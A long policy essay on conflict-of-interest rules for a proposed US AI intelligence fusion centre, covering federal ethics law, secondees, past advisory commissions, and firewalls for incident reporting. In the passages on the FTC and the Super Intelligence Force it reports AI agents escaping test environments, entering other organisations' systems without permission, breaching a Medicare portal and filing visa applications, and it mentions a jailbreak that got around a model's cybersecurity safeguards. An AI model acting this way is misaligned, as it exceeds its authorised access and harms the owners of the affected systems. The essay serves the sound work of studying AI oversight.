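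### Disclosure, sale, waiver and the next job

An ethics officer cannot spot a conflict without knowing what people own. Senior officials publish their finances. Less senior staff whose duties could create a conflict normally file a confidential form that stays within their agency. In July 2026 the Office of Government Ethics' *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (2026) kept this arrangement for career staff whose jobs the government had moved into a new category of policy-related posts. Most people who draft assessments would therefore disclose nothing to the public. That is understandable for intelligence staff, whose names may be secret, but it means outsiders have to trust the ethics officer to catch conflicts.

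An employee who finds a conflict can recuse themselves, which means taking no part in the matter. They tell whoever assigned the work, and should not supervise a subordinate who does it. They can also sell the asset, after which section 208 no longer bars them from the work. If an agency orders the sale, the employee may be able to defer the tax.

An agency can also ban a type of investment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, certain staff at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency may not own even $2,000 worth of shares in commercial banks. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission banned its staff from holding funds that concentrate on the companies it directly regulates, according to a list of rules from the Office of Government Ethics. An AI centre's host could similarly ban staff from owning shares in AI developers, chip makers and large cloud companies. This would cover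 the analyst with the Nvidia shares, however the courts define a "particular matter".

A waiver lets an official take part despite a conflict of interest. Whoever appointed the official must agree in writing beforehand, after full disclosure, that the interest is too small to affect the official's work. The test is easier for temporary experts on advisory committees, because the government's need for them only has to outweigh the possible conflict. A fusion centre's staff would probably have to meet the harder test, because they write assessments and do not sit on a committee. Anyone can request a copy of a waiver, but the agency can remove classified details.

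The limits on later employment are weaker than many people assume. Under section 207, former officials may never lobby the government on behalf of someone else about a specific case they worked on, such as an investigation of one company. The ban lasts two years for cases that were only under their authority during their last year in government. Some senior officials also may not lobby their old agency about anything for a year. But section 207 lets all of them take a job with a frontier developer as soon as they leave, and most can advise it behind the scenes. A separate law bars certain officials who worked on large contracts from accepting pay from the contractor for a year.

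### A secondee assesses a rival

Suppose a privately owned AI developer lends an engineer to ODNI for a year. She has unvested shares, which she will receive in stages if she stays employed by the developer. The company values them at $400,000. The centre asks her to judge whether a competitor's unreleased model is dangerous enough for officials to request a delay.

The exchange law makes her a federal employee under section 208. Her advice would be about one company's product, so this is a particular matter. A delay would affect her own employer fairly directly, because it would give the employer more time to sell without competition.

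She has two financial interests in that outcome. One is her unvested shares, which count because the test is whether she could gain or lose. They count even though the company is private because, according to FEDweek, the Office of Government Ethics looks at the effect on the company's finances, whether or not it would show up in the stock price. The other is her employer's financial interest, which the law treats as hers while she works there.

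Small shareholdings are exempt only if the shares are publicly traded. The limit is $15,000 for shares in the company under review (as of June 2026) and $25,000 for shares in another company that the review affects. In the regulation's closest example, an adviser may therefore review a new cancer drug while holding $20,000 of shares in the maker of the only similar drug. For general rules that affect a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total. Holdings of a spouse and minor children count towards all these limits.

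| Stake in the competing developer | May the person assess the rival's model? |
| --- | --- |
| $20,000 of publicly traded shares | Yes |
| $30,000 of publicly traded shares | Only with a waiver, or after selling at least $5,000 worth |
| $500 of shares in a private company | Only with a waiver, or after selling them |
| No shares, but a job there | Only with a waiver, or after leaving the job |

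The engineer therefore has to recuse herself. She cannot sell shares she does not yet own, and giving them up would not help while her employer's interest still counts as hers. A waiver is possible in theory, but the official signing it would have to decide that a developer has no substantial interest in its competitor being delayed, and I doubt that many ethics officers would want to sign that.

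<br>

Since 2024 the exchange law has barred secondees from accessing trade secrets and proprietary information that would give their own company a competitive advantage, such as a rival's unreleased test results. Section 208 waivers do not lift this bar.

This makes it hard for a centre staffed by secondees to assess developers. If six developers each lend an engineer, an assessment of any one developer affects the other five, so all six engineers have to recuse themselves. They could still trace foreign hackers or study how criminals get around safeguards. For advice on a competitor's model, the centre would have to ask an engineer who still works at a company and attends the meeting as its representative. That advice would be legal and just as biased as a secondee's, but everyone would know whom the engineer represents.

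### Can she keep the shares?

Section 209 forbids anyone except the government from paying a federal employee for government work, and both the employee and the payer can face prosecution. The intelligence exchange lets a company keep paying its secondee, yet lists section 209 among the laws that apply. Presumably the company can pay the secondee's ordinary salary but not a bonus for their work at ODNI.

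The Justice Department considered a similar question for Tech Force, a programme that brings in technologists from more than 20 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. Its Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concluded in March that shares awarded earlier can keep vesting while their owner is on unpaid leave in government. The lawyers found no "intentional, direct link" between the shares and the government work if the company had made the award beforehand, under its normal pay policy, and treated people on other kinds of leave the same way. They also advised companies to make any discretionary awards before nominating people, so that the shares would not look like a reward for joining the government.

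OPM, the federal personnel agency, argued that it was common sense not to treat pay for past work as pay for government service. That seems right, if incomplete. Most engineers would stay in their current jobs if joining the government meant losing several years of shares.

But the opinion rests on assumptions that fit a fusion centre badly. It assumes that the employer is a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers, and that the employee is fairly junior, works on a separate technical project, does not make policy, and stays out of anything affecting the company. It also expressly excludes shares in start-ups. An engineer from a private frontier developer who helps to assess the AI industry could not rely on it with much confidence.

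Several ethics lawyers dislike the arrangement even for Tech Force. Richard Painter, who advised the George W. Bush White House, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that advising the government on AI while owning AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his day. He thought the danger was section 208, which the opinion hardly discussed. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing technologists it had just pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company. Her question is a fair one for a centre too, because well-paid permanent experts would need far fewer exceptions.

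### When the company has the conflict

A secondee who owns no shares may still work for a company that has a stake in the answer. Procurement law has the most developed rules on this kind of conflict. Decisions on contract disputes, mainly by the Government Accountability Office, recognise three kinds of organisational conflict of interest, and all three could arise in a fusion centre.

Unequal access to information occurs when a company learns something through government work that its competitors do not know. A developer would gain this advantage if its staff saw a rival's test results or learned before anyone else which abilities the government planned to test for.

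Biased ground rules arise when a company helps write the rules of a competition it then enters. In an AI centre, a developer could help design the test that decides which models need a government review. Even if its engineers did not try to cheat, they would naturally think of the dangers they had already dealt with, so their own model would do well.

Impaired objectivity means that a company judges its own work or a competitor's. The clearest case is asking a developer to assess the security of its own data centres.

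A law of December 2022 required regulators to update the rules on these conflicts, and they proposed a new version in January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, to keep only what was required by statute or essential to sound purchasing. Agencies began using the new text through temporary "deviations" before the formal rule-making. The rewrite did not abolish the duty to deal with these conflicts, because the 2022 law is still law and the three categories come from decided cases. But companies have to check which wording an agency has adopted.

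The larger problem for a fusion centre is that these rules apply only to purchases. If Microsoft rents classified computers to the centre and also joins as an unpaid member, supplying evidence and commenting on drafts, the procurement rules cover only the rental contract.

The intelligence exchange's rules go only slightly further. A company does not have an organisational conflict merely because it lends or borrows staff. If the facts of a secondment and "the nature of any contract" create a conflict, the agency must avoid, neutralise or mitigate it. A company with no contract could easily fall outside that wording.

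The centre could fix this itself by copying the three categories into its membership agreement. Members would not see competitors' secrets, would not write the tests that officials use to judge their own products, and would not grade themselves or each other. They could comment on a draft test in writing, and the centre could share each member's comments with the others.

### Balanced and open advice

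The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs groups of outsiders who advise the government. An agency must give such a committee a written charter and a fairly balanced membership, and prevent special interests from having undue influence. The agency must announce meetings in advance, and the public can normally attend them and read the committee's papers. A federal official attends each meeting and can adjourn it. Committees can close a session to discuss classified information or trade secrets, but they must justify doing so.

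An AI fusion centre could avoid most of these rules. The act does not apply to committees set up or used by the CIA, and the DNI can exempt ODNI's committees on national security grounds. The Secretary of Homeland Security can also exempt committees, and did so for the council that ANCHOR-CI replaced. CAISI has no comparable exemption, so a civilian host would face the strictest rules.

The act does not apply to committees made up entirely of federal officials. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled on a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, whose meetings energy lobbyists had reportedly attended. It held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. A centre that lets companies speak but leaves the decision to officials would therefore probably be exempt. This arrangement is the safest way to protect the centre's judgements, but it also removes the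 public's right to see who said what.

Balance is hard to define. A committee made up of one person from each of six developers represents those competitors equally but leaves out everyone else. Courts have been reluctant to tell agencies whom to appoint, so a biologist or a hospital's security chief who was left out would have little chance of winning a seat by suing.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

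The fullest American precedent is a commission that Congress created in August 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Senior members of congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce chose the other three. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google and still owned billions of dollars' worth of shares in its parent company, Alphabet. He also remained a paid technical adviser there until early 2020.

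Four other members held senior jobs at large technology companies: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andy Jassy at Amazon, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google. All four companies sold cloud computing, and in December 2022 the Pentagon chose them to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The contract shows how much business the members' employers hoped to do with the government the members were advising. It does not show that the commission influenced the award, since these companies were also the largest American suppliers.

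The rest came from universities, research institutes, investment and government. They included Robert Work, the vice chair and a former deputy defence secretary, and Jason Matheny, who then ran a research centre at Georgetown University.

The law creating the commission treated its members as federal employees, so they had to follow ethics rules. The public could look up where members worked but not what they had invested in. In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule. Perhaps the most useful lesson for anyone designing a fusion centre is that a chair could follow the rules and still invest in the industry he was advising the government to support.

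The commission also did much of its early work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in September 2019 for access to its records and meetings. In December Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 the judge ruled that it could be both, and that the commission had to open its meetings. The commission held public sessions from July, about eight months before its final report.

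The report came out in March 2021 and ran to more than 700 pages. It warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and proposed doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion. It also called for large subsidies for chip making, tighter export controls on chip-making machines, and a national computing service for researchers.

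Critics argued that these proposals served the members' interests. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued that the computing service would send public money to the big cloud providers, although it was presented as a way to reduce dependence on them. Others objected that a race with China had become a reason to spend more and regulate less, and that companies that wanted both were helping to define the race.

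Defenders can point out that few people understood large AI systems in 2018 without having worked for a company that built them. Congress adopted many of the commission's recommendations. Those on chips are the strongest evidence in its favour, because none of its members was an executive at a chip maker and both parties later supported subsidies and export controls. The critics' strongest evidence is the cloud proposal, which would have directly benefited several members' employers.

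Neither side can show what a panel without these ties would have written. The warning about China doesn't settle the question, because it covered the decade to 2031 and applied only if American policy stayed the same. If the commission had published each member's holdings and recorded who proposed, opposed or stayed out of each recommendation, readers could at least have compared the cloud proposal with the chip proposals.

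### Britain, the UN and the EU

Britain dealt with a similar problem by asking an appointee to sell some of his investments. In June 2023 it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. He had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would want to test. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building foundation models (the large general models behind products such as chatbots) or tools to make those models safe.

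This was a stronger safeguard than the American commission's confidential forms because it removed the most obvious conflicts before the work began. It still depended on which interests the government counted as conflicts. A start-up that uses another company's model can gain or lose from a finding about that model, and an investor who sells their holdings still has friends in the industry and may want to make deals there later.

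In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. These rules prevent any one company from dominating the panel but allow employees of AI companies to serve on it.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Its scientific panel advises the European Commission on general-purpose AI and can alert it to serious risks. The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and their declarations of interests are public. The independence requirement would exclude the secondee, her colleagues and probably half the people who know most about training a frontier model. The EU can accept that loss more easily than a fusion centre could, because it has legal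 powers to demand information from developers. A centre that relies on companies to share information voluntarily needs their staff to explain it.

### Which safeguards stop what

The table lists the safeguards from strongest to weakest, judged by how much of a bias each one can prevent.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping people with industry ties out of the judgement | Direct gain and loyalty to an employer | Bias in the evidence that companies supply |
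| Banning or selling investments | Gain from shares | Loyalty, friendships and hopes of a job |
| Recusal | Work on a matter with a known conflict | Broad questions, and conflicts that nobody spots |
| A firewall around competitors' secrets | Unfair commercial advantage | A biased opinion based on other evidence |
| Balanced membership | Control by one company | An interest that all the members share |
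| Limits on later lobbying | Trading on contacts in an old case | Pleasing a future employer while still in government |
| Public disclosure | Hidden interests | Open ones |
| Confidential disclosure | Very little, unless an ethics officer acts on it | Anything the officer misses or allows |

Disclosure ranks near the bottom of the safeguards, although the others depend on it. An ethics officer cannot order someone to sell shares that the officer does not know about. But disclosure alone does not change anyone's incentives, and some people may feel freer to push their employer's view once they have declared their interest.

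A fusion centre could sensibly combine a small permanent staff who own no AI shares and write the judgements, secondees who work on threats from outside the industry, and engineers who answer technical questions openly as representatives of their companies. Some of the missing expertise could come from research centres that take no money from developers, which the Federation of American Scientists memo proposes for testing. The centre could publish the interests of its board and outside advisers even if its analysts' names had to stay secret.

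That would leave the hope of a well-paid job with a developer as the main personal conflict. Section 208 applies once an analyst starts negotiating for such a job, but not while the analyst is only thinking about it. A rule against working for any frontier developer for two years after leaving the centre would help, but it would also put off many of the people the centre most needs unless the government paid them something for the wait.

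## When the government is also customer, regulator and promoter

The government has its own stake in what a fusion centre finds, which ethics rules for secondees and members do not address. The Pentagon buys AI from the developers whose information the centre would need. The Commerce Department controls exports of their technology and promotes American sales abroad. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate these companies, the Justice Department can prosecute them, and the President wants them to beat China. A developer that tells the centre about a dangerous flaw cannot be sure which part of the government will respond.

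| Role | Who holds it | How it could distort a centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Pentagon, intelligence agencies | Officials may not welcome a finding that a model they have bought is unsafe |
| Export controller | Commerce Department | Companies may describe a dangerous ability vaguely, for fear of losing sales |
| Regulator | FTC | A report of an accident could become evidence in a case |
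| Prosecutor | Justice Department | Company lawyers may tell staff to put nothing in writing |
| Promoter | White House, Commerce Department | Good news about American AI may get more attention than bad news |

These roles also conflict. If a model can find software flaws without help, the Pentagon has more reason to buy it and the Commerce Department more reason to restrict it. A developer that wants a defence contract will stress the ability, while one that fears export controls will play it down. The centre's analysts may have to compare the two descriptions.

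The government's role as promoter could affect analysts even when no company is involved. *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump has called fears about AI's threat to humanity a hoax. An analyst who found good evidence for one of those fears would have to contradict the President in writing.

### The June order against Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American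 use of export controls of this kind.

Officials cited national security. Anthropic said the narrow jailbreak behind the order was a possible way around safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. It also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Outsiders could not check either account, because the government had not published the order when *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared in Just Security.

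Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he had been losing influence and that the dispute restored it. A senior official praised him for "fixing a problem". This does not prove that he acted for his own benefit, but other developers could see that an official had gained from taking on one of them.

Axios also reported that Amazon had told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that it had concerns about safety at Anthropic, but did not report whether those concerns led to the order. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, is one of its main cloud suppliers and builds competing models, so its motives would be hard to judge.

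On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Fable 5 now passes some cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

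The government's defenders can say that officials acted quickly against a possible danger and lifted the order after 18 days, once the company made changes. Hersman calls the government's use of its powers "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and writes that trust between the two sides is low. Both descriptions could be fair, since an order can have a good purpose without following a clear procedure.

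A developer would learn that a single way around its safeguards can get its best product taken off the market, that no published standard defines how serious the problem must be, and that cooperation helped to end the ban. It might therefore report as little as possible before an order and cooperate fully after one, even though a centre needs early warnings.

### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the terms of a sale. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

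Two courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

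The government's argument has some merit, because an army that plans operations with a model needs to know that the supplier will not change it during them. But every developer that updates its models can influence them, so the same reasoning could apply to any company in a dispute with the Pentagon.

The dispute was about a contract, not a report to a fusion centre, but it shows how an honest technical report could hurt the company that wrote it. Suppose a developer discovers that a routine update has made its model refuse some military planning tasks, and tells the centre so that others can look for the same fault. The Pentagon's lawyers could cite the report as proof that the developer cannot be trusted not to alter its models. The developer's own lawyers would anticipate this and might advise it to fix the model without telling the centre.

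### The FTC and the escaped agents

In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

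In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

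The FTC has good reason to investigate, because a company may well be deceiving customers if it advertises an agent as safe while knowing that the agent breaks into strangers' computers. There is also evidence that developers do not always warn people promptly. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the FTC's investigation could be expensive and force the company to change how it designs its models.

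A developer would learn from this case that disclosing an accident does not prevent an investigation and may help start one. Companies will probably keep disclosing accidents that outsiders are likely to discover, because hiding them could lead to a worse case later. They have less reason to disclose near misses, such as an agent that found a way out of its test environment but did not use it. A centre would want to know about these because other developers could close the same gap before anyone was harmed.

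METR's inclusion matters for the choice of host because a non-profit that holds several companies' test results can still be investigated, even if it is independent of the government.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

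The Accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and a separate internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then test the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

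Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timetable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

An outside auditor's findings would be valuable to a fusion centre because they would not come from the people who built the model. But under the Accord, the auditor's reports go to the company's board, so officials would still have to persuade the company to share them.

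### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the Accord. Fortune reported that it is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with industry and civil society, including consumers and religious groups. It is also supposed to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, so promotion is part of its job. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

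The Force has four leaders. Jay Clayton, the DNI, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel agency and was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

This puts several of the government's conflicting roles on one small committee. Ferguson is investigating companies with which the Force must work, and he was present when they signed the Accord. According to Stan, Michael will build the system through which developers warn the government about break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks. Michael's department, the Pentagon, is also fighting Anthropic in court and calls the company a security risk. An Anthropic engineer who discovers a jailbreak may therefore have to report it to a system that an official from that department built.

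On 15 October the Force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. The Force asked the President's science advisers for a report on the risks of AI, including threats to infrastructure, biological dangers and loss of control over models. The report may come from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Sacks, who reportedly lobbied Trump in May against a 90-day review of new models.

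That week the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Demanding prompt notice is reasonable, especially after the Medicare breach. But a company that faces punishment for reporting late also needs to know that reporting early will not harm it just as much.

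Critics have focused on what the Force lacks. Stan notes that it has no budget or legal authority, and Geller that it does not include CISA. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump did not say what powers it would have. The lack of legal authority may be less reassuring to companies than it seems, because Ferguson and Michael can still use their own agencies' powers. CISA's absence is probably a greater loss, because CISA already has working channels for companies' reports.

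Clayton has defended the group's "diverse skill sets". He expects rules to develop through discussion, as they did in finance, where companies worked out risk models with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired. He also told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". That is a fair argument for a policymaker to make, but it is awkward coming from Clayton because he oversees estimates of who is first.

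### One person in charge of policy and intelligence

Clayton became DNI in August 2026, after serving as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. In October he also took charge of White House AI policy, which made him responsible for broad domestic discussions of technology and the economy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November he took on a third post, as acting national cyber director, until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

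By convention, American intelligence analysts describe a situation and policymakers decide what to do about it. The separation is useful because people who have chosen a policy tend to want evidence that it is working.

Suppose officials ask whether China would catch up if American developers paused for three months. After the September lunch at the White House, Clayton said on television that nobody there should think a pause was "a good strategy". As DNI he approves the priority of the question and oversees the agencies that answer it, and as head of AI policy he uses the answer. Analysts who conclude that a short pause would do little harm must tell their own chief that one of his arguments is weak. Without ordering any changes, he could soon teach them what he preferred by sending back unwelcome drafts with twenty questions and approving welcome ones the same day.

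An accurate judgement is also less convincing when it comes from someone with a stake in it. Clayton told Congress that a series of technology outages in November appeared to have unrelated technical causes, and he said on television that no foreign state was behind them. No public evidence contradicts him. But he was about to take over the office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, and a sceptic could point out that a technical fault reflects better on that policy than a successful attack would.

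There is a good case for having one person coordinate AI policy. In June, Lutnick was handling the order against Anthropic while Bessent and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, clashed over the government's response. A company would have found it easier to deal with one official who could speak for the whole government. Clayton also seems to take the dangers seriously. At his confirmation hearing he called AI "not only an opportunity but a threat". *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that he had received mostly positive reviews in Washington by mid-October. Someone who reads the secret reports every day can also act on them without waiting for a briefing.

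These arguments support having a coordinator more than they support giving the job to the DNI. The National Security Advisor can read the same reports without being in charge of the agencies that write them. If Clayton keeps both jobs, he could let his deputy approve assessments of AI and send them to the President without changes. That would help somewhat, although the deputy would still work for him.

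### Firewalls, safe harbours and a neutral host

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme that asked pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, and protected those who did. The FAA soon decided that the scheme would work better if reports did not go to the FAA itself, because it could suspend a pilot's licence, so NASA took over receiving them in 1976. NASA has received more than a million reports, and it removes the names before publishing what it learns.

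The FAA may not use reports submitted to NASA, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. It also waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

An AI centre could have a similar firewall, as Hersman proposes. The FTC, the Pentagon's buyers and the Commerce Department's export officials could not use a company's report against it. The ban should cover leads as well as evidence. A ban on quoting the report would do little to protect the company if an FTC lawyer could read in it that an agent escaped on 3 May and then demand every document from that day. The FTC could still act on what it learns from customers, journalists or the company's own employees.

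A safe harbour would go further for honest accidents, while still letting victims sue. The government could promise not to fine a company for an accident, or count it against the company in a bid for a contract, if the company reported it within, say, 72 hours, told the truth and fixed the problem.

An equivalent of NASA for AI is harder to find in the United States. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence cannot fine a developer, but its director leads AI policy alongside the chairman of the FTC. CAISI is not a regulator, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order. A federally funded research centre would be less exposed to these conflicts, though it would need a sponsor that did not also buy the developers' models. Moving a centre out of an enforcement agency therefore helps only if the new host's leaders do not have enforcement jobs elsewhere.

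AI companies would also be harder to keep anonymous than pilots. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity because there are many thousands of pilots, but if an anonymised report describes an unusually capable model, officials may be able to guess which of six companies submitted it. The firewall would therefore have to work even when everybody knows who wrote the report.

These protections would probably not have prevented the three disputes of 2026. The developers had already made the escapes public, the supply-chain designation arose from a contract, and any sensible firewall would have an exception for the kind of danger that officials cited in June. The protections would mainly help with problems not yet known outside the company. A better remedy for a dispute like the one in June is to require officials to give written reasons, let the company's engineers answer them within days, and state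 the conditions for lifting the order.

### What should pass through the firewall

Companies could use these protections to hide wrongdoing. Under a badly written rule, a developer that had lied to customers about its safety tests could give the real results to the centre and then claim that the FTC was not allowed to see them. A better rule would protect only the report to the centre, so the FTC could still demand the original test results from the company if it had another reason to investigate. Employees would also stay free to take their concerns to a regulator.

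Some information should leave the centre whether or not the company agrees.

| What the report shows | Who should be told | What they may do to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user is planning a serious attack | The FBI, at once | Ask for evidence about the user |
| A model or a break-in puts lives or essential services in imminent danger | Agencies that can stop it and the people at risk | Restrict the model while the danger lasts |
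| The company or its staff committed a serious crime, such as knowingly selling to a sanctioned buyer | The Justice Department | Investigate and prosecute |
| The company deliberately lied to the centre | The Justice Department | Investigate, with no protection for the false report |
| The company had an accident or a near miss and is fixing it | Other developers, without the company's name | Nothing on the basis of the report |

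The exception for imminent danger needs a narrow definition, or officials could use it whenever they are worried. It could require a specific harm that might happen within days and the company cannot or will not prevent alone. The centre's lawyers could decide within hours whether a report meets that test, record their reasons, and tell the company what they passed on unless that would alert a suspect. An agency that received the report could then restrict the model but not fine its developer. Officials and Anthropic would probably still have disagreed in June about whether the jailbreak met this test, but they would have been arguing about the same question.

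Even with these exceptions, some companies would avoid penalties they deserved, because regulators would never hear about a careless mistake. That is acceptable if the report lets five other developers fix the same weakness, but much less so if one developer reports the same kind of escape four times in a year. The safe harbour could therefore expire for a company that keeps repeating a mistake it has promised to fix.

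## Oversight and how to tell whether a centre works

A firewall that keeps regulators out of a fusion centre's files also makes it harder for outsiders to notice bad work. The largest test case is the network of US state and local fusion centres, which have run on public money for about two decades, with a few company staff and access to federal intelligence. Federal officials have had great difficulty showing what these centres achieve.

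### The state and local centres

Before the attacks of September 2001, police in several states stopped some of the future hijackers for traffic offences. Local forces and federal agencies had no routine way to compare what they knew, so states opened fusion centres for this purpose in the few years after the attacks. There were 72 by 2012, according to Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012). The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute, more recently counted 80.

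States and cities run the centres, and police provide many of the staff. The federal government supports them with grants, guidance, training and sponsorship for security clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also lends them intelligence officers, who turn local information into reports for the federal government.

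Most companies that work with fusion centres either report suspicious activity, such as a stranger photographing a power station, or receive warnings. A few have placed their own employees inside a centre, as Boeing did in Washington State. In testimony to Congress, the National Fusion Center Association (2026) listed both police forces and private-sector partners as taking part in work that includes identifying threats and analysing intelligence.

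Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the centres collect information about private citizens and often share it with companies. A 2019 report in *The Guardian* suggests why that matters. According to the report, officers from Oregon's fusion centre were on a police email list about opponents of a proposed gas pipeline, along with a public relations executive who had helped police with publicity during an earlier pipeline protest.

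### The Senate investigation of 2012

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the most thorough study of the centres' work. Tom Coburn, a Republican, led the study, and Carl Levin, a Democrat, also signed the report. Their staff examined draft intelligence reports that DHS officers at the centres filed from April 2009 through April 2010.

Reviewers in Washington cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, or 31 per cent, often because they contained nothing useful or might break rules protecting Americans' privacy and freedom of speech. Concerns about privacy and civil liberties contributed to 40 of the cancellations. One draft described a Muslim community group's reading list, and another described a motorcycle club's leaflet on how members should behave if police stopped them.

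DHS published 386 unclassified reports from the same period, but only 94 had any connection with terrorism. It published most of those 94 months after the officers had submitted them. More than a quarter appeared to duplicate a faster FBI process, and one repeated information from a months-old Justice Department press release.

The investigators also checked the successes DHS had chosen to show them. The Washington Times (2012) reported that they found no case where a centre had made a "clear and unique intelligence contribution" that helped to catch a terrorist or stop a plot.

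One of the failures is especially relevant to a centre that would handle cyber threats. In November 2011 the Illinois centre reported that hackers in Russia had broken into a water district's control system and burned out a pump. Federal investigators found that nobody had hacked the system. A contractor on holiday in Russia had logged in months earlier at the district's request, which the centre would have learned by phoning the contractor.

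DHS could not say how much it had spent, and its estimates of federal support since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Some of the money went on purchases that had little to do with intelligence. San Diego's centre spent nearly $75,000 on 55 flat-screen televisions for "open-source monitoring", which its officials said meant watching the news.

DHS had also commissioned its own assessment of the centres in 2010, which found widespread weaknesses. When the subcommittee asked for it, DHS first denied that it existed, then argued about whether Congress could have it, and finally handed it over.

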